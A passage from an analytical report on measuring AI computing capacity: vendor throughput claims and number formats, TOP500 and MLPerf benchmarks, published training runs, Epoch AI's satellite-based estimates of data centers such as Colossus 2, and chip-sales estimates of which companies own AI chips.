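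Oracle (2025) makes the highest claim, advertising up to 16 zettaFLOP/s for Zettascale10, a design that links Nvidia chips in several data centers. *OCI redefines top-level AI performance with Zettascale10 and Acceleron* (Zeichick, 2025), an article on Oracle's site, gives the maximum as 800,000 chips. TechRadar calculated that this amounts to 20 petaFLOP/s per chip, which matches Nvidia's rating for its Blackwell chips at 4 bits with sparsity. Nvidia rates the same chips at about 5 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits without sparsity, and on that basis the full system would have about a quarter of the advertised throughput.

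Oracle uses the Zettascale10 design at the site it developed with OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that Abilene and SpaceX's Colossus 2 together had about 2.1 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, by Epoch AI's count. A full Zettascale10 system would have about 2 million, so Abilene alone was well short of that.

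Meta has described some of its clusters by chip count and others by power. In March 2024 it announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s, each with a peak of about 49 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits, and it built a 100,000-chip cluster later that year. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the much larger Prometheus and Hyperion projects and gave their planned size in gigawatts.

### How the figures mislead

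The throughput of Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, depends heavily on the number format. Lux has just over 4,000 AMD chips. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its peak as 317 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits, 20 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits and 40 exaFLOP/s at 4 bits. It reached 221 petaFLOP/s on a standard 64-bit test, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). All four figures are correct, although the largest is about 180 times the smallest.

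Google compared speeds at different precisions when it said that an Ironwood pod had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's top-ranked supercomputer. It divided the pod's 8-bit peak by El Capitan's measured 64-bit speed of 1.7 exaFLOP/s. El Capitan has roughly 45,000 AMD processors, and AMD rates each at nearly 2 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits without sparsity. Its 8-bit peak is therefore close to 90 exaFLOP/s, about twice that of the Ironwood pod.

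Microsoft made a similar comparison in September 2025, when it said that Fairwater, its data center in Wisconsin, would deliver ten times the performance of the world's fastest supercomputer. Ten times El Capitan's 64-bit score would be about 17 exaFLOP/s. Fewer than 9,000 H100s have a combined 8-bit peak that high, and Microsoft was planning to install hundreds of thousands of newer chips. The claim is of little use for estimating Fairwater's throughput unless Microsoft also specifies the benchmark and number format.

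Companies can also report gains per server instead of per chip. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says in *Trainium3 UltraServers Now Available* that a Trainium3 server has up to 4.4 times the compute of a Trainium2 server. The new server holds 144 chips and the old one 64, so each chip is only about twice as fast.

The sizes given for the largest systems in the table are design maximums. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google's Virgo network can link more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips, and that its software can scale a training cluster to more than a million. AWS supports clusters of up to a million Trainium3 chips, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* (2025). None of these statements describes a cluster of that size in operation. In April 2026, Amazon still expected much of Anthropic's Trainium3 capacity to come online later in the year.

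Claims about future chips are even less reliable, since companies can change their targets. In December 2025 AWS said Trainium4 would have six times Trainium3's 4-bit throughput. A year later it raised the target to ten times, with the first servers due in the second half of 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026).

### The TOP500

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by measured speed. Operators run High Performance Linpack, a program that solves a large set of simultaneous linear equations with 64-bit numbers. For *n* equations in *n* unknowns, the standard method takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations. Dividing that number by the running time gives a score in FLOP/s. Operators choose *n*, usually so that the problem nearly fills the machine's memory, because larger problems keep the processors busier.

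The top ten systems did not change between June and November 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The scores below come from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) for the first five and IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) for the rest.

| Rank | System | Operator or location | Linpack score, exaFLOP/s |
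|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre, Shenzhen, China | 2.198 |
| 2 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | 1.809 |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | 1.353 |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, US | 1.012 |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | 1.000 |
| 6 | HPC7 | Eni, an Italian energy company | 0.572 |
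| 7 | Eagle | Microsoft | 0.561 |
| 8 | HPC6 | Eni | 0.478 |
| 9 | Fugaku | Japan | 0.442 |
| 10 | Alps | Switzerland | 0.435 |

The national machines mostly do science and government work. El Capitan's tasks range from national security to scientific research, according to SlashGear's *The Top Supercomputer In The World Is Also The Largest*. LineShine and Fugaku have run the brain simulations described earlier. AI is becoming a larger part of this work. About half of Lux's time will go to the Genesis Mission, a US government program that applies AI to scientific research, and the rest will be available to AMD. Oak Ridge says Lux will run conventional simulations and will also train and run AI models.

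Linpack suits supercomputers unusually well because its calculation is regular and reuses each number many times after fetching it. LineShine reached about 80% of its theoretical peak on Linpack, according to TOP500 (2026). On HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on moving data to and from memory, it reached 22 petaFLOP/s, or 1% of its Linpack score. On HPL-MxP, which does most of its arithmetic at lower precision, it reached 7.92 exaFLOP/s, 360 times its HPCG score.

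Most large AI clusters are absent from the Top500 list. Entry is voluntary, and The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* notes that some operators run the Linpack benchmark while testing a new machine but don't submit the results. China's national laboratories and the University of Illinois's supercomputing center boycott the ranking. Running Linpack on an AI cluster takes expensive chips away from other work to measure 64-bit arithmetic, which AI rarely needs.

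Some newer AI chips would also score badly. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 teraFLOP/s at 64 bits but the later GB300 at less than 2 teraFLOP/s, because the company gave up 64-bit performance for faster low-precision arithmetic. A cluster of 10,240 GB300s would have a 64-bit peak below 20 petaFLOP/s, less than the 22.7 petaFLOP/s needed for 100th place in November 2026. The combined score of all 500 machines rose only 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s, while Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. The organizers say that growth has moved to what the industry calls "AI factories".

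Microsoft's Eagle is the only machine from a hyperscaler in the top ten of the TOP500 list. It has 14,400 H100s and achieves 39 teraFLOP/s per chip on Linpack, which uses 64-bit numbers. Meta achieved about ten times that throughput per H100 when it trained Llama 3, because training used 16-bit numbers.

### MLPerf Training

The MLPerf Training benchmark is closer to what AI developers do. MLCommons, an industry consortium, specifies a model, a dataset and a target level of quality, and each entrant's result is the time it takes to train the model to that level. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, entrants repeat each run, discard the fastest and slowest times and average the others, which leaves an uncertainty of about 5% for most tests. In the "closed" division, everyone must use the same model. Entrants must also declare whether customers can already buy or rent their system.

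In the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training, the two largest entries used 10,240 chips each: Nvidia ran GB300s and Microsoft ran the slightly older GB200s (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). Google ran 8,192 Ironwood chips, nearly a full pod, while the largest AMD entry had 128 chips (Hardwareluxx, *MLPerf Training v6.1*). At 8-bit precision, the Nvidia cluster has a peak of about 50 exaFLOP/s and the Google cluster about 38 exaFLOP/s. These results are good evidence that systems of this size exist and that their chips can work together on one job.

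Benchmarks also show how much efficiency a cluster loses as it grows. One test uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). NVIDIA (2026) reported that 1,024 of its new Vera Rubin chips completed the test in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes. Quadrupling the number of Vera Rubin chips from 256 to 1,024 made the test almost four times as fast, a scaling efficiency of about 97%.

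The largest clusters in the June 2026 round were much less efficient. The times below are from Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0*. It labels them as seconds, but NVIDIA (2026) gives the fastest as 2.02 minutes.

| Chips | GB200, minutes | GB300, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 27.6 | – |
| 2,048 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| 4,096 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

With 16 times as many GB200s, the test ran only about eight times as fast, so each chip contributed about half as much. Communication between chips accounts for some of this loss. A larger cluster also processes more examples at once, and may need more examples in total to reach the target. Fixed delays take up a larger share of a run that lasts two or three minutes than of one that lasts months, so the loss could be smaller in a long training run.

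Hardwareluxx found that software improvements had raised performance on unchanged Nvidia hardware by 20% to 85%, depending on the model. A utilisation figure can therefore become outdated even when the chips stay the same.

MLPerf results provide little information about the largest clusters or a company's total capacity. Each test covers only part of a large model's training, and the results are given as times rather than FLOP/s. Koparkar's list of entrants includes Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Even the 10,240-chip entries used far fewer chips than Colossus 2, which has about 550,000 according to Hardwareluxx.

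### Published training runs

A training run can show what a cluster sustains for weeks on a developer's real work. Meta published an unusually detailed account of one in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

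6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For most of the run Meta used about 16,000 H100s, each of which sustained roughly 400 teraFLOP/s:

16,384 × (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s

At 6.5 exaFLOP/s, the whole run would take about 68 days without interruptions. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, most of them unplanned and often due to faulty hardware, but still kept the cluster training more than 90% of the time.

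Meta calculated a utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on how it set up the run. That is fairly typical of developers' published figures. In 2022 Google reported 46% for its PaLM model and estimated about 21% for OpenAI's older GPT-3.

These percentages use the chip's 16-bit peak, because Meta trained with 16-bit numbers. Llama 3's utilisation was about 20% when measured against the H100's 8-bit peak, which defines the H100-equivalent. Assuming 40% utilisation of Meta's 16,000 H100-equivalents would therefore overestimate the run's sustained throughput by a factor of two. Developers have published few utilisation figures for large runs that used 8-bit numbers.

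The largest training run known by late 2026 was for Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 13 times as much as Llama 3. At the speed of Meta's cluster, the run would have taken almost two and a half years. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could have done it in about 72 days. Even if xAI had spread the work over a full year, its machines would have had to average 16 exaFLOP/s.

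Grok 4 is the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, though there may well have been larger ones since. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would use close to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, but no developer has reported a run of that size.

Most leading developers no longer disclose how many chips they used, for how long or at what utilisation, so it is hard to tell whether a new model needed a larger cluster, a longer run or better software. The published runs set a minimum for what some companies' machines have sustained on a single job. Meta's figure of 6.5 exaFLOP/s, for example, excludes whatever the rest of its chips were doing at the time.

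## Data centers measured from satellite images and permits

AI chips produce so much heat that a data center's cooling equipment usually stands outside, where satellites can photograph it even if the company keeps its chip counts secret. Epoch AI combines such photographs with permits and company statements to estimate the computing power of individual sites. In late November 2026, its database covered 99 data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts (GW). SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a similar model to companies instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The Federation adds that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the images.

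### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and older databases. Its researchers then search satellite images for three features that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of freshly cleared land there. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

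Permits add details that satellite images lack. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. When companies install enough backup power to run the whole site at full load, as they often do, the generators' total capacity is a guide to the site's peak power. The largest AI data centers increasingly have less backup than that. Permit applications can also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner.

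The cooling equipment is better evidence of what a site can run now. In sharp images (30 cm per pixel or less), researchers can count the fans on each unit. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and it uses the model to predict how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The site's IT power follows:

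IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

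The last step is to convert power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the other parts of the server and the network equipment between servers. Photographs do not show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from the chips the owner was buying about three months earlier. A wrong guess can change the result greatly, since GB200 systems do about 1.7 times as much arithmetic per megawatt as H100s.

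Sometimes a company discloses the number and type of its chips. Epoch AI can then calculate throughput directly, by multiplying the number of chips by their rated peak, and can work out the power without using the cooling equipment:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Epoch AI considers this method more reliable and checks it against the cooling estimate, but most companies do not disclose the numbers the method requires.

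### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, that means a range from about 710 to 1,400 MW. Larger errors are possible because a cooling unit's actual capacity can be half or twice the predicted figure, depending on how the operator runs it. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost perfect. In other cases, they were between 77% and 118% of a reference figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. But the researchers had tuned the model on these reference figures, so the close match is not an independent test.

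The model can give badly wrong estimates if someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, not cooling towers.

It is also hard to tell from outside when a finished building starts operating. In March 2026, two new buildings at Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that OpenAI uses, looked complete, but few cars were parked beside them. Epoch AI had put their opening at April 1. Three weeks later, Oracle posted that only 200 MW was operational at the site, about the capacity of the first two buildings. Epoch AI then moved the date to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

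### The largest operating sites

On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked the New Carlisle site in Indiana first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis followed with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which moved it into first place. The table uses the later figures.

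| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Chips | IT power, MW | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Nvidia Blackwell | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | Nvidia Blackwell | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
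| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | mostly Nvidia | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | mostly Nvidia | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, now belongs to SpaceX.

New Carlisle has 26% more power than Abilene but 20% less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Newer chips will make rankings by power and by computing capacity differ more. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that another Oracle site for OpenAI, 20 km from the one in Abilene, will have 1,400 MW and about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. That would be 1.7 times Abilene's power and more than 3.5 times its computing capacity.

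A quarter of Abilene's total depends on an assumption about when two of its eight buildings began operating. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six buildings, with 618 MW in all, but gave no date for the remaining two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes that the last two were operating by November 1, because Building 8 looked about as finished in March as Building 3 had looked seven months before it opened. The evidence for each building's power is better, with six estimates from different sources putting the whole-facility figure between 139 and 190 MW.

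The ranking also depends on what counts as one site. SemiAnalysis puts two groups of Google campuses at the top of its list, one around Omaha and one around Columbus, Ohio, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. It estimates that the Columbus group has more than 1 GW of computing capacity, only about half of it for AI. Epoch AI lists many of the Google campuses separately, and none of them is in its top five.

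### Colossus 2, step by step

Colossus 2 is unusually well documented because its owner, SpaceX, described the site's chips in its S-1, the registration statement a company files before it first sells shares to the US public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches three phases in the filing to satellite and drone images.

| Phase, by date of Epoch AI's estimate | Chips added | "Compute power" in the S-1 | Total IT power | Total H100-equivalents |
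|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 110,000 GB200 | about 210 MW | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers. The three phases add up to about 830 MW, and multiplying by 1.14 for the network and other equipment gives 946 MW. The throughput comes from the number of chips:

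440,000 chips × 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits

Dividing by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s gives 1.112 million H100-equivalents.

SpaceX called the chips "processors", which could mean single chips or GB200 modules with two chips each. Its power figures make single chips much more likely. The first phase has 210 MW for 110,000 processors, or about 1.9 kilowatts each, which is roughly what one Blackwell chip and its share of a server need.

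The images show that the company had installed enough cooling and power for these chips. In September 2025 the site had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and several gas turbines that were not yet fully connected stood just across the state border in Mississippi. By October the turbines looked connected. Large arrays of fans appeared beside the buildings over the following months. By mid-June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. Both figures are slightly below 946 MW, but the difference is well within the method's margin of error. The third phase was still a plan in the S-1, and this equipment is the main evidence that SpaceX completed it.

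Satellite images can also show that a claim is exaggerated. In January 2026 Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, announced that Colossus 2 was running at a capacity of 1 GW, according to Infobae's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026). Satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 MW, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*. Epoch AI's estimate for that month is 239 MW.

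Two disclosures provide a rough check on Epoch AI's figures for SpaceX. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Colossus 1, which it rents, had more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips; Epoch AI had estimated 340 MW and 276,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together was about 1.29 GW by the end of June. SpaceX reported 1.4 GW for the whole company on June 30, according to Heffernan's market commentary *SpaceX*. The company multiplied the number of chips installed by their power draw, so its figure may include chips that were not yet running. Heffernan's other figures need care, because he lists Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana as having 1,632 MW "live" when that is Epoch AI's projection for 2028.

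SpaceX's total had reached 1.7 GW by September 30, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. Epoch AI's early-November figure for Colossus 2 still reflected the site as it was in June, which probably explains much of the jump to 1,246 MW later in November. At that size, its peak would be about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits.

In early December Musk said that Colossus 2 would roughly double its power within 30 days, to about 2.5 GW (*Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер станет в два раза мощнее*, 2026). The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional electric utility, had just connected the site to its grid. Musk said this would add almost 1 GW, but the utility did not confirm the amount (Skidmore, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, 2026). SpaceX also has a permit for 41 gas turbines totaling 1.2 GW. The grid connection and turbines would together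 supply about 2.2 GW, so Musk's target would require another source, even before counting the power for cooling.

### The growth of the single-site record

The record for computing power at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 set a record of about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus then each held the record before Colossus 2 passed one million H100-equivalents in mid-2026.

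Epoch AI fitted the trend to only a few record holders, and the size and opening date of each are uncertain. When it randomly varied the data to reflect this uncertainty, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI published the analysis in June 2026, and later data fit it well. Extending the trend to the end of November gives about 1.46 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2.

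The record for power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, or about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most of the growth in computing has therefore come from larger sites, and the rest from chips that do more arithmetic per watt.

The largest sites that Epoch AI expected for 2028, as of November 6, are all in the United States.

| Site | Owner | Projected IT power, MW |
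|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,925 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 1,750 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 1,632 |

Hyperion's projected computing capacity was near the top, at about 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Projections of computing capacity are less certain than projections of power because the companies may not have chosen their chips yet. On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. It now expects the site to use a mix of Nvidia's new Rubin chips and older GB300s.

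Epoch AI's early forecasts were more accurate about size than timing. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which is close to the latest estimate. It also predicted that whole-facility power would pass 1 GW at Colossus 2 in February 2026 and at Abilene in July. By Epoch AI's later figures, Colossus 2 passed 1 GW between April and June, and Abilene around November.

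### Chinese sites

Huawei, which designs China's Ascend AI chips, runs a large data center at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 8 bits. This computing capacity was 7% of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 at the time.

Horinger has less than a fifth of the electrical power that Colossus 2 had in that comparison, and its chips provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. A Chinese company using these chips would need about 2.5 times as much electricity to match the computing capacity of an American site that uses Blackwell chips.

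Epoch AI dated each building's opening from small visual clues. Moving fan blades leave colored streaks in satellite images because the camera records different colors at slightly different moments. These streaks showed that the first building was cooling something in June 2025. In March 2026, water vapor rose from that building's towers but not from another building, where a crane was still at work. By May, the other building had moving fans and cars parked in front, so Epoch AI counted it as operational. The northern part of the campus has too little cooling equipment to suggest that it is for AI.

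For the number and type of chips, Epoch AI relied on other evidence, including reports that about 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger area were occupied. Such evidence can change quickly. On November 6 Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 after concluding that most of the chips there were not the Ascend 910Cs it had assumed. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed.

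Horinger is smaller than another Chinese AI data center, Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, which Epoch AI estimated in June at about 130,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a tenth of the latest figure for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI looks most closely at the United States and may have missed a large site elsewhere.

### What the images leave out

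Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's installed AI computing power as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest includes many sites below 100 MW, which are harder to find but could add up to a large total. Some bigger buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard data centers, which can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, have no obvious fans outside.

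The estimates are for power capacity, and actual use is lower. Epoch AI considers an average draw of 60–80% of capacity typical, which would put Colossus 2's use at about 750 to 1,000 MW.

The users of a site are often uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* marks Google DeepMind's use of that site as speculative. The users of Colossus 2 are known, but outsiders cannot see how much of the site each one has. An operator can also divide a large site among several customers or run many jobs on it at once.

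Even specialists can find it hard to judge a building's purpose. In April 2026, Epoch AI cut its projected capacity for Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.0 million after an industry expert said that several buildings it had counted as AI data centers had other uses. It is even harder to tell what work AI chips do, and counting a site's fans would not reveal it. SpaceX is adding two sites to Colossus 2, known as Gun Range and Spam, with the same type of Nvidia chip in both. ServerNews reports that Spam will be used for inference and that Gun Range may be for training.

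## Chip sales and who owns the chips

Epoch AI's satellite survey covers less than half of the world's AI computing power. Sales records cover much more, because a handful of companies design nearly all AI chips and most of them report their revenue every quarter. From these records, Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025:

20,000,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 8 bits

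The chips' combined peak throughput is 40 zettaFLOP/s. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Some published totals are smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the figure at more than 15 million in January 2026. Stanford University's AI Index gave 17.1 million, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. Much of the difference probably comes from the cut-off dates, since the total grew by about 4 million in the last three months of 2025.

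### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware each quarter, but usually not how many chips it sold. Epoch AI divides the revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and then divides each part by an estimated price:

number of chips = revenue from a model ÷ average price

Estimates of chips sold based on revenue depend on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had earned roughly $126 billion from the H100 and the similar H200 by October 2025. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

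In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave shipment figures that allow a rare check on Epoch AI's model. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. He was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, the two errors together made the model's total about 0.85 million H100-equivalents too low, or roughly 5% of the world total at the time.

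Estimating the number of Google's TPUs takes more steps. Google designs them with Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their manufacture and sells them to Google, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was $20 billion in its 2025 financial year. About $13 billion of that came from custom AI chips, including around $12 billion from Google. To estimate the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of its silicon, memory and packaging, then allows for Broadcom's profit margin, which it estimates at about 60%. At that margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

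Epoch AI bases its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 on Amazon's statement in February 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million of the chips. Its estimate for Huawei's Ascend chips combines outside analysts' estimates, which vary widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascends for 2025, while the US Commerce Department projected only 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

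### Dividing the chips among owners

Nvidia's filings give the revenue shares of its largest direct customers without naming them, and many of those customers assemble servers for someone else. Epoch AI therefore starts from Nvidia's statement to investors that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data-center revenue for most of 2025. Epoch AI interprets this group as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, excluding Meta, which has no cloud business.

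Omdia, a research firm, estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Meta had said that it planned to buy 340,000 that year. Either Meta bought far fewer than planned or Omdia's count was too low. Epoch AI suggests that Omdia may have covered only part of the year.

The companies' reported capital spending helps correct estimates of how Nvidia's sales are split among them. Analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, which is implausible because AI was driving that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. This check is less reliable for Google and Amazon because both also spend heavily on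 data centers for their own chips, and Amazon builds warehouses too.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, 2025 | Own chips, H100-equivalents | All AI chips, H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 9% | almost 4 million | about 5 million |
| Microsoft | 21% | not counted | roughly 2.5–3.2 million |
| Meta | about 13% | not counted | about 2.3 million |
| Amazon | about 9% | about 0.9 million | roughly 2.0–2.5 million |
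| Oracle | 7–8% | none | roughly 0.9–1.1 million |

The totals for Google and Meta are Epoch AI's. The ranges for the other three companies come from two rough calculations and are not confidence intervals. Nvidia chips make up a little over 60% of the world total, according to Epoch AI, or about 12 million H100-equivalents. Multiplying that by each company's share, and adding Amazon's Trainium2 chips, gives the low figures. These omit chips from AMD, a smaller rival of Nvidia that sells mainly to Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They also don't account for hyperscalers' discounts, which Epoch AI thinks buy them 3% to 6% more chips per dollar. For the high figures, hyperscalers hold 71% of the world total, or 14.2 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting Google's and Meta's holdings leaves 6.9 million, and dividing that among the other three in the same proportions gives the high figures.

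Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for Google's TPUs. Epoch AI says most of its 90% intervals for individual chips extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. Errors in the companies' totals are also correlated. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, Microsoft and Meta probably both own more, and their ranking stays the same.

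### Why Google leads

Google buys less than half as much from Nvidia as Microsoft does. Its lead comes from TPUs. It received roughly 2 million of them a year in 2024 and 2025, at a much lower price per unit of computing than Nvidia's customers pay. The first column of figures below gives Epoch AI's price estimates, and the second gives peak 8-bit throughput per dollar for chips sold in the last quarter of 2025, from another Epoch AI analysis.

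| Chip | Estimated price | Throughput per dollar (H100/H200 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | $22,000–30,000 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia GB200, per chip | $33,000–42,000 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia GB300, per chip | $38,000–49,000 | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about $4,000 | 4.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | $3,400–5,000 | 5.9 |

Profit margins explain part of the gap. Nvidia keeps about 75% of a chip's price as gross profit, compared with 60% for Broadcom, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $4,000 at Nvidia's margin and $2,500 at Broadcom's. The comparison also somewhat understates Google's and Amazon's costs, because the prices leave out their own spending on chip design.

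Epoch AI could assign every TPU to Google until the end of 2025. Google now also sells TPUs for use in customers' own data centers, and it first included these sales in its cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*. Anthropic overtook Google as Broadcom's largest customer in Broadcom's May-to-July quarter, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代 カスタムチップが性能でもGPUを凌駕*.

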